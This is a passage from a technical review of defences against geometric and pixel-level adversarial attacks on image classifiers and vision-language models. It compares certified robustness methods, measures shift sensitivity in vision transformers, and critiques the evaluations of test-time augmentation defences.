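| Restricted ImageNet | 78% | 50 | 62% | 50% | 100 |
| ImageNet | 38% | 50 | 12% | 6% | 100 |

The best-known of these figures is the 50% of Restricted ImageNet inputs certified at 30 degrees, but it has a serious limitation. Like all the ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet certificates, it formally holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random, such as one using a worst-of-10 attack. Bounding the error over all of the attacker's angles took too long on large images, so the researchers used the largest error among ten randomly chosen angles. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 certificates do not have this restriction. All of these figures replace those in the conference version of the paper, which were affected by an error in the code.

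Most of the computation goes into the inner votes. On Restricted ImageNet, 50 rotated copies with 2,500 noisy versions of each copy require 125,000 passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, 200 copies with 15,000 versions of each require three million.

The number of rotated copies limits what the vote can prove. At the settings used for MNIST, 200 unanimous copies give a radius of 57.2 degrees, which is also the reported median radius, so at least half of the certified digits had reached the limit set by sampling. On CIFAR-10, the vote can certify 30 degrees with at most one dissenting copy out of 50, but with about 17 out of 200. This explains why using more copies raised certified accuracy from 19% to 25%.

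The inner votes also reduce accuracy, because the base classifier must recognise images that are rotated, noisy and blurred. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56%, against 91% for the ordinary network in the heuristic test. Fischer and colleagues name robustness to pixel changes as the main limit on their method. The attacker in this setting cannot change pixels freely, and the method needs this robustness only to absorb interpolation error.

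### Pixel noise against rotations

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified rotations without rotating any copies at prediction time. Its classifier votes over copies with pixel noise only, and it uses rotations in proving that the vote will hold.

The proof for one test image has three steps:

1. Rotate the original to many closely spaced angles across the attack range, for example 556 angles on CIFAR-10. At each angle, run the noise vote and compute its certified radius in pixel space.
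2. Find the greatest distance, also in pixel space, between an image at any angle in the range and the nearest of these test images.
3. If that distance is smaller than the smallest radius from step 1, and every test image received the correct label, then so does every image in the range.

The second step must cover untested angles. Li and colleagues measure distances at a finer set of angles, with 200 points in each gap, and add an allowance, calculated from the pixel values, for how fast the image could change between those points. The finer search does not use the network and takes less than two seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. There are no errors from repeated rotation, because the attacker rotates the image only once and the defender does not rotate it.

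The certificate covers every angle in the range, not only random ones, which makes it stronger than the ImageNet results of 2020. Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each data set and, at 99.9% confidence, certified 97.4% of the MNIST images against rotations of up to 50 degrees. On CIFAR-10 they certified 70.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 63.6% for up to 30 degrees, and on ImageNet they certified 30.4% for up to 30 degrees. Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

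These certificates greatly reduce clean accuracy on ImageNet, where the undefended network classified 74.4% of images correctly. The table shows the effect of the noise level, measured on a scale of pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Certified at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

With the middle setting, the defended network's measured accuracy under adaptive rotation attacks was 37.8%, compared with 37.0% for the undefended network. The defence therefore hardly helped against the attacks that Li and colleagues tried, but it did prove, for 30.4% of the images, that no other rotation in the range would succeed. On CIFAR-10 the defence also provided proofs, and it raised accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 69.4%.

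Against shifts, Li and colleagues did vote over shifted copies, using the theorem for additive transformations. They moved images by whole pixels to avoid interpolation and filled the gaps by reflecting the image. The certified accuracy was 80.8% on CIFAR-10 for shifts of up to 20 pixels and 50.0% on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels.

The proof assumes that shifts with reflection add up exactly, but on a canvas of fixed size they do not. Shifting the row 1, 2, 3, 4 one place to the right gives 2, 1, 2, 3, and shifting it back gives 1, 2, 3, 2, so the 4 is lost. The proof works if pixels wrap around, or if the defender can recover what the attacker pushed out of the frame. For an ordinary image, where neither condition holds, the figures for shifts are less certain than those for rotations.

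Whole-pixel shifts also allow a simpler proof. There are only 49 shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, so a tester can classify all 49 versions of a known image and check whether the label changes. Li and colleagues mention this kind of enumeration as an alternative that also works with black edges.

### Randomness in the attacker's own parameters

Alfarra and colleagues avoided interpolation error by defining the attack differently. In their setting, the attacker changes the parameters of a transformation, and the defender adds random noise to those parameters before the program transforms the image. If the attacker chooses 20 degrees and the defender's random number is 5, the program rotates the original by 25 degrees in one step, so the theorem holds exactly.

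Certified accuracy in this setting reached 96.9% on MNIST for rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 10 degrees. At 100 degrees it was at least 80% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each certificate used 100,000 random copies to estimate $p_A$, with a 0.1% chance of error.

The setting fits a simulator that draws a scene from a chosen camera angle, where a defender can change the angle before rendering. A defender who receives a finished photograph cannot do this, because the attacker has already interpolated and cropped it. DeformRS's 91.8% therefore does not mean that it protects a received CIFAR-10 image better than TSS, which has 70.6%. Alfarra and colleagues also say that the two are not directly comparable.

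Alfarra and colleagues' method can certify several changes together, which the other methods mostly cannot. An affine transformation, which covers any mixture of rotation, shift, scaling and shear, has six parameters, and the defender adds noise to all six. They certified 79.8% of MNIST images and 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images against every combination of rotations of up to 10 degrees, changes of scale of up to 20% and shifts of up to about 4 pixels on MNIST or 5 on CIFAR-10. As before, this assumes an attacker who can only set the parameters.

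A more general version lets the attacker move every pixel separately. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against movements with a combined $\ell_2$ norm of at most 2 pixels. This limit is small, since shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel has a norm of 32. The guarantee therefore covers every kind of movement, but only changes that are hard to see.

### A network that imitates the transformation

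Some image changes, such as zoom blur and pixelation, have no simple rule for combining two of them into one. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate such a change and prove the guarantee for the imitation. The imitating network has the form

$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big),$$

where $F_1$ encodes the strength $\theta$ of the change, $F_2$ encodes the image, and $H$ turns the sum back into a picture. The defender adds random noise both to $\theta$ and to the sum inside the network. The extra noise covers the part of the change that does not add up.

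If both kinds of noise are normal with the same standard deviation, the certified radius is the one from the 2020 theorem divided by a number $M^*$. Let $a$ be the rate at which the encoding $F_2$ of the attacked image changes as the attack grows stronger, and $b$ the rate at which $F_1$ changes with the defender's $\theta$. Then

$$M^*=\max\sqrt{1+\|a-b\|_2^2},$$

where the maximum is over all strengths that the attacker and the defender may use. If the two rates are always equal, $M^*$ is 1 and the defender loses nothing. The more they differ, the smaller the radius. $M^*$ does not depend on the classifier, only on the imitating network.

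The guarantee depends on how accurately the network imitates the transformation, because a real attacker uses the real one. Hao and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of the mismatch and argue that the effect is negligible in practice. That may hold for blur, which changes each pixel according to its neighbours. But rotations move content much further, and the imitation networks in the attacks on BaRT were poorly suited to such movement. GSmooth adds little for a defender who votes over rotations and shifts, because Hao and colleagues claim their best results for blur and loss of image quality, and their formula for shifts reduces to the 2020 theorem.

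### Deterministic verification

Other methods prove, without random copies or a vote, that a network's label is constant over a range of angles. They compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel could take over that range, then carry these limits through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no angle in the range can change the label. This result is certain, rather than true only at a given confidence level.

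The limits grow looser at each layer. Treating every pixel separately allows combinations of values that no single rotation could produce. In 2019 Balunović and colleagues tightened the limits by making them depend on the angle, so pixels that change together stay linked. The verifier also splits wide ranges of angles into narrower ones, which improves precision but takes longer.

Li and colleagues compared these methods with theirs. The table gives certified accuracy against rotations. A dash means the method could not handle networks of that size.

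| Method | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits for each pixel | 20.2% | 0.0% | – |
| Balunović and colleagues | 62.5% | 10.6% | – |
| Fischer and colleagues, error bound for each image | 37% | 22% | 16%, random attacks only |
| Li and colleagues | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% |

Deterministic verification came close to the best result from sampling for small rotations of small images. It fell far behind at 30 degrees, where Li and colleagues allowed the older programs 1,000 seconds per image. It did well on MNIST, where Fischer and colleagues report that Balunović's team certified 87% of digits at 30 degrees in 35 seconds each, and up to 97% with more computation.

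*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a verifier from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It tightens the limits further and runs on graphics processors, and its designers claim better precision and speed than earlier work. They have released the program, so others can check the claim. Such verifiers suit aviation because a regulator may prefer a guaranteed result for a small network to a 99% certificate for a large one. A verifier also doesn't slow the deployed system, because it runs beforehand on known images.

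### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the family of transformations it was proved for. Most of the rotation certificates assume that the attacker does not also shift the image, but the 2019 attack did both and caused far more errors than rotations alone. The theorem cannot simply use the angle and the two shifts as its parameters, because applying one transformation after another does not add their parameters. For example, shifting an object to the right and then rotating the image puts the object in a different place from rotating first and then shifting. These certificates also do not cover perspective changes, bent surfaces or objects in front of the target.

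A certificate against rotations also does not protect against pixel attacks. Li and colleagues certified accuracy of 55.2% on CIFAR-10 and 26.6% on ImageNet against a combination of rotations of up to 30 degrees, brightness changes of up to 20% and pixel changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.05. But the usual CIFAR-10 pixel attacker, who may change every value by 8 levels out of 255, can reach a norm of 1.74, about 35 times that limit.

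Even within its family, a certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. It guarantees that the right label stays the most likely one, but not that its probability stays high. In the example with 1,000 unanimous copies and a radius of 36.9 degrees, each copy still has at least an 87% chance of the right label after an attack of 20 degrees, and a vote over ten copies would be right more than 99% of the time. Near 36.9 degrees, the guaranteed chance falls to about one half, and a ten-copy vote could go either way. A defender who certifies with many copies but deploys a small vote should therefore claim a smaller range than the certified radius.

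## Shifts, patches and averaged views in newer vision models, 2023 to 2026

Engstrom and colleagues tested their vote on convolutional networks. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches before processing it. CLIP-style models, which match images with captions, often use a vision transformer to process the image. So do many vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Researchers have measured how several of these models respond to the worst small shift, but have published much less about rotations.

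### Why a patch grid makes shifts matter

A typical vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its first layer multiplies the pixel values in each patch by learned weights to produce a list of numbers called a token. The network then adds a code for the patch's position to each token, and later layers compare the tokens with one another.

Each weight belongs to a fixed place inside the patch. When the picture moves one pixel to the right, every pixel is multiplied by a different weight, and one column of each patch moves into the next patch. For example, a single row of pixels might be split into patches four pixels wide, with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1. A bright pixel with the value 5 at the start of an otherwise black patch gives a token of 5. If the row shifts by one pixel, the token becomes −5. If it shifts by four pixels, the next patch's token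 is 5 instead.

In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) examined which layers depend on the grid. Full self-attention, which compares all the tokens, does not, so a plain vision transformer's sensitivity to shifts comes from its patches and position codes. Some faster designs add a second grid that is also sensitive to shifts. Swin compares tokens within square windows, and Twins combines such windows with a step that compares every token with a reduced set drawn from the whole image.

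Cutting an image into patches is the same as running a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. Convolutional networks also skip positions when they shrink their internal grid, but usually by a factor of two at each step. A vision transformer shrinks the grid by a factor of 16 in one step, so an image can align with the patch grid in 256 (16 × 16) ways.

### Accuracy under the worst shift

Ding and colleagues drew 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels for each image and kept the most harmful one. Michaeli and Soudry (*Alias-Free ViT*, 2025) tried all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction. They used XCiT, a transformer that cuts the image into patches gradually, with several small convolutions. Both sets of tests used cyclic shifts. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

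| Network | Unaltered | One random shift | Worst shift found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 75.5% | 75.0% | 53.8% |
| Twins-B | 80.6% | 79.9% | 62.4% |
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | – | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | – | 70.9% |

A random shift hardly changed the accuracy of the first two networks, but the worst of 30 shifts lowered it by about 20 points. Average accuracy understates the instability because a shift can also correct a wrong label. ViT-S gave an image and its shifted copy the same label only 87% of the time.

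Redesigned networks avoid most of these losses. Ding and colleagues based the network's grid alignment on the image's content, using the same principle as adaptive polyphase sampling. Their version of ViT-S scored 76.4% whether or not the image was shifted. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023), Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues likewise reached full consistency in four other transformer designs, including Swin.

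Shifts by a fraction of a pixel weaken this guarantee. When Michaeli and Soudry added adaptive polyphase sampling to XCiT-Nano, its accuracy stayed at 68.4% under whole-pixel shifts but fell to 62.9% when the attacker could also shift by half-pixels. Their own design, which filters out detail too fine for the next, coarser grid to represent, scored 69.5% in the half-pixel test. Training the larger XCiT-Small with this design took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 hours for the ordinary version.

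### Shifts that bring in new content

When a camera turns slightly, it loses a strip of the scene at one edge and gains a strip at the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by cutting 224-pixel crops from slightly larger photographs. They chose 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop, so lost content could not explain a changed label.

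The test included OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large set of unlabelled images. AFC is a convolutional network designed to withstand cyclic shifts. The table gives the share of images that kept the same label, whether or not the label was correct, so the last three columns are not robust accuracies.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 1 pixel | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
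|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 91.6% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 90.5% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 95.9% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 87.7% |

Training on billions of images has not removed the problem. OpenCLIP was slightly less stable than ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network trained on ImageNet alone. But Shifman and Weiss had OpenCLIP label images by finding similar examples, and its usual method of matching captions might give different figures. DINOv2 did better, but an attacker with nine pixels to use could still change the label of about one image in six.

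A model's internal description of an image can also change while the label stays the same. Shifman and Weiss used each model's description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For about 40% of images, some one-pixel shift changed which picture OpenCLIP or DINOv2 retrieved. This matters for systems that use such a model as a component without using its labels.

Michaeli and Soudry ran similar tests and published the results as plots, which show that a network's resistance to one kind of shift is a poor guide to its resistance to another. The plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under whole-pixel crop shifts, but under shifts by fractions of a pixel it did better than XCiT, Swin and CvT, which all borrow ideas from convolutional networks.

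### Choosing one crop instead of voting

Shifman and Weiss also proposed a defence that needs only one forward pass. It uses a fixed formula to score every smaller crop of the image, then classifies only the crop with the highest score. A shifted image still contains most of the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest and the network receives identical pixels. The scoring does not require object recognition, and one version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers.

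If the winning crop is equally likely to lie anywhere, simple counting limits the attacker's chance of success. For an image $n$ pixels wide, crops $k$ pixels wide and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, that chance is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With 140-pixel crops from a 224-pixel image, the limit is 9% for one-pixel shifts and 58% for nine-pixel shifts. The measured results were much better because a good classifier often gives different crops the same label. With the random-pattern version, DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel shift for 98.7% of images and under every shift of up to nine pixels for 89.9%. Its clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

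An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image to this defence, unlike with a random vote. But the proof covers only whole-pixel shifts. A rotation interpolates every pixel, so the rotated image no longer contains the original crops, and there is no reason to expect the defence to choose the same one.

### One random shift against a pixel attack

The patch grid also affects pixel attacks. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) attacked the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, then cyclically shifted the attacked images before passing them to the model. In one example, a three-pixel shift restored the correct answer, but a 14-pixel shift did not.

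LLaVA's patches are 14 pixels wide. A 14-pixel shift moves each patch to a neighbouring position with its contents intact, so the attacker's changes still line up with the weights they were designed for. A three-pixel shift regroups the pixels into different patches. Of the many shift distances tested, attacked images recovered least at one and two patch widths, and the same was true in two other vision-language models. Xie and colleagues had found in 2017 that moving an image by one pixel could undo a pixel attack, but the cause is easier to see in these newer models because the patch grid is so coarse.

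SmoothShift, the defence built on this finding, applies two random operations to each image. It smooths the image with one of three filters that average neighbouring pixels, then shifts it cyclically, rotates it or changes its scale. The model processes only this altered copy, so there is no vote or average across copies.

The main tests used a pixel attacker who knew the model but not the defence. The attacker ran up to five rounds of 100 steps each and kept the worst result. The table gives accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, with changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 per pixel. The attacked figures come from 500 images and the clean ones from the full set.

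| Model | Clean, no defence | Clean, SmoothShift | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, SmoothShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6% | 45.8% | 10.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.1% | 66.9% | 4.4% | 56.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 76.5% | 74.9% | 18.3% | 67.2% |

Most of the gain came from shifting, rotating and rescaling the image. On LLaVA, these changes alone gave 40.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 29.2% for smoothing alone.

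Chen, Ouyang and Wu also tested attackers who knew about the defence. An attack built for one shift usually did less harm when the defender used a different one. They then used EOT, averaging the attack over random draws of both operations. This lowered accuracy, and more draws generally lowered it further, but it stayed above the undefended model's. They give these results only as a plot.

Scoring higher than the undefended model shows little, because that model scores only 10.9%. The attack may also have been too short, since Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand steps against their random transformations. The evaluation kept the same random setting for each image in all five rounds. If a deployed system drew a new setting for every query, an attacker would get a new chance each time, and there would be no vote to outweigh an unlucky draw.

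### Averages over 64 views of an image

*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP against pixel attacks by combining predictions from many altered copies of an image, called views. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". R-TPT makes a batch of 64 views with AugMix, which blends several random chains of image operations. AugMix's standard operations include rotations and shifts. R-TPT then adjusts the numerical form of the descriptions' wording to suit the image, and takes a weighted average of the predictions.

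Earlier methods adjusted the descriptions to lower the entropy of the average prediction, which makes that prediction more confident. Sheng and colleagues split this quantity into two parts. If $p_b$ is the prediction for view $b$, $\bar p$ the average over $B$ views and $H$ the entropy, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(H(p_b)+\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big).$$

The second term measures how far each view's prediction lies from the average. Lowering it brings the predictions closer together, which can do harm when the attacked image has moved the average towards a wrong label. R-TPT therefore lowers only the first term, using the views with the most confident predictions.

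In the final average, a view gets more weight if its CLIP embedding is similar to those of its nearest neighbours. The attacked original's embedding tends to differ from those of its altered copies, so the original gets a weight close to zero.

The attacker in these tests could change each pixel by up to 4 levels and took 100 steps. The attack was built on plain CLIP, without knowledge of the defence. Over eight data sets, CLIP's average accuracy under attack was 3.0%. A plain average over the views raised it to 33.7%, and R-TPT raised it to 41.2%. Clean accuracy was 61.4% for CLIP, 58.4% with the plain average and 61.1% with R-TPT.

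One of the eight data sets, of aircraft photographs, should not count because every method has exactly the same accuracy on it with and without the attack, which suggests that the attack never ran properly. Across the other seven data sets, mean accuracy under attack is 0.0% for CLIP, 35.2% for plain averaging and 43.7% for R-TPT. Most of the gain came from averaging, and the adjusted descriptions and weights added about 8.5 points.

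On a set of human actions taken from videos, cutting the number of views from 64 to 16 lowered accuracy under attack only from 41.0% to 40.0%, and reduced the time per image from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds. *SS-TPT* (2026) also claims strong robustness with few views. It uses a measure of each view's quality both to adjust the model and to make the final prediction.

Sheng and colleagues justify their choice of attacker by arguing that real attackers work from public models and do not know what a defender has added. This is true of some attackers, but it does not show how well R-TPT would withstand an adaptive one. Guo and colleagues made a similar assumption when they tested their random crops in 2017, and EOT broke that defence the following year.

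### Weighting views by agreement

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* includes the adaptive test that R-TPT lacks. Its method, SAFER, classifies the original image and four altered views. Each altered view gets a smoothing or frequency filter and up to two more random operations, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 20% of the image size.

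SAFER measures how closely the network's internal features for each view match those for the other views. It drops the view that matches least and averages the class probabilities of the rest, giving more weight to views that match more closely. It computes the weights from a whole batch of images, not from each image separately.

The experiments used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, so they are not evidence about transformers. A method called Tent kept adjusting the network to the images it received, so one attacked image could spoil later predictions. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, but had no access to the defended network and built the attack on a separate one.

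When the researchers attacked every image in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy was 27.8% with Tent alone, 76.8% with a plain average over the views and 79.8% with SAFER's weights. SAFER lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. But JPEG compression alone, with a single copy of each image, reached 75.8%, so most of the protection against this attack did not require several views.

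An attacker who knew the defence and used EOT removed nearly all of its protection. On the paintings, accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% when the attack used one random draw per step, and to 6% or 7% when it averaged over eight. The plot of this test starts at 80% to 84% under the ordinary attack, although the paper's tables give about 73% for SAFER on the same images. The drop is far larger than this discrepancy. Weighted and plain averages ended at almost the same accuracy, which suggests that better weights would not have prevented the drop.

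### Voting against a spatial attack

None of these papers tests a vote or an average over copies against an attacker who chooses the rotation or shift. In R-TPT and SAFER, the defender may rotate and shift the copies, but the gains were measured only against pixel attacks. The results don't show how either method would handle an image that the attacker had rotated by 25 degrees.

The papers do not measure accuracy under the worst rotation either. Chen, Ouyang and Wu found that the accuracy of their three vision-language models on clean images changed little under single cyclic shifts, but this is an average, and the same kind of average did not show a loss of more than 20 points in ViT-S.

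The shift measurements give some reason to try a vote. Suppose a network mislabels an image at 5% of the allowed shifts, scattered across the range. The worst of 30 random shifts then causes an error 79% of the time, but a vote over ten copies would almost always be right. Ding and colleagues found high accuracy under random shifts and much lower accuracy under the worst one, which would fit many images of this kind. They did not report whether the bad shifts were scattered or close together, which would determine how well a vote worked.

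The defender can also base the sampling range on the patch size. If patches are 16 pixels wide and the defender draws shifts uniformly from 16 consecutive whole-pixel values along each axis, every alignment is equally likely, wherever the attacker has moved the picture. The attack could then change the vote only through the position codes, the image edges or shifts by fractions of a pixel. The 2019 range of 5% either way spans about 22 pixels on a 224-pixel image, so it would cover every alignment, though not equally often. This does not apply to rotations, which change the contents of the patches as well as their alignment.
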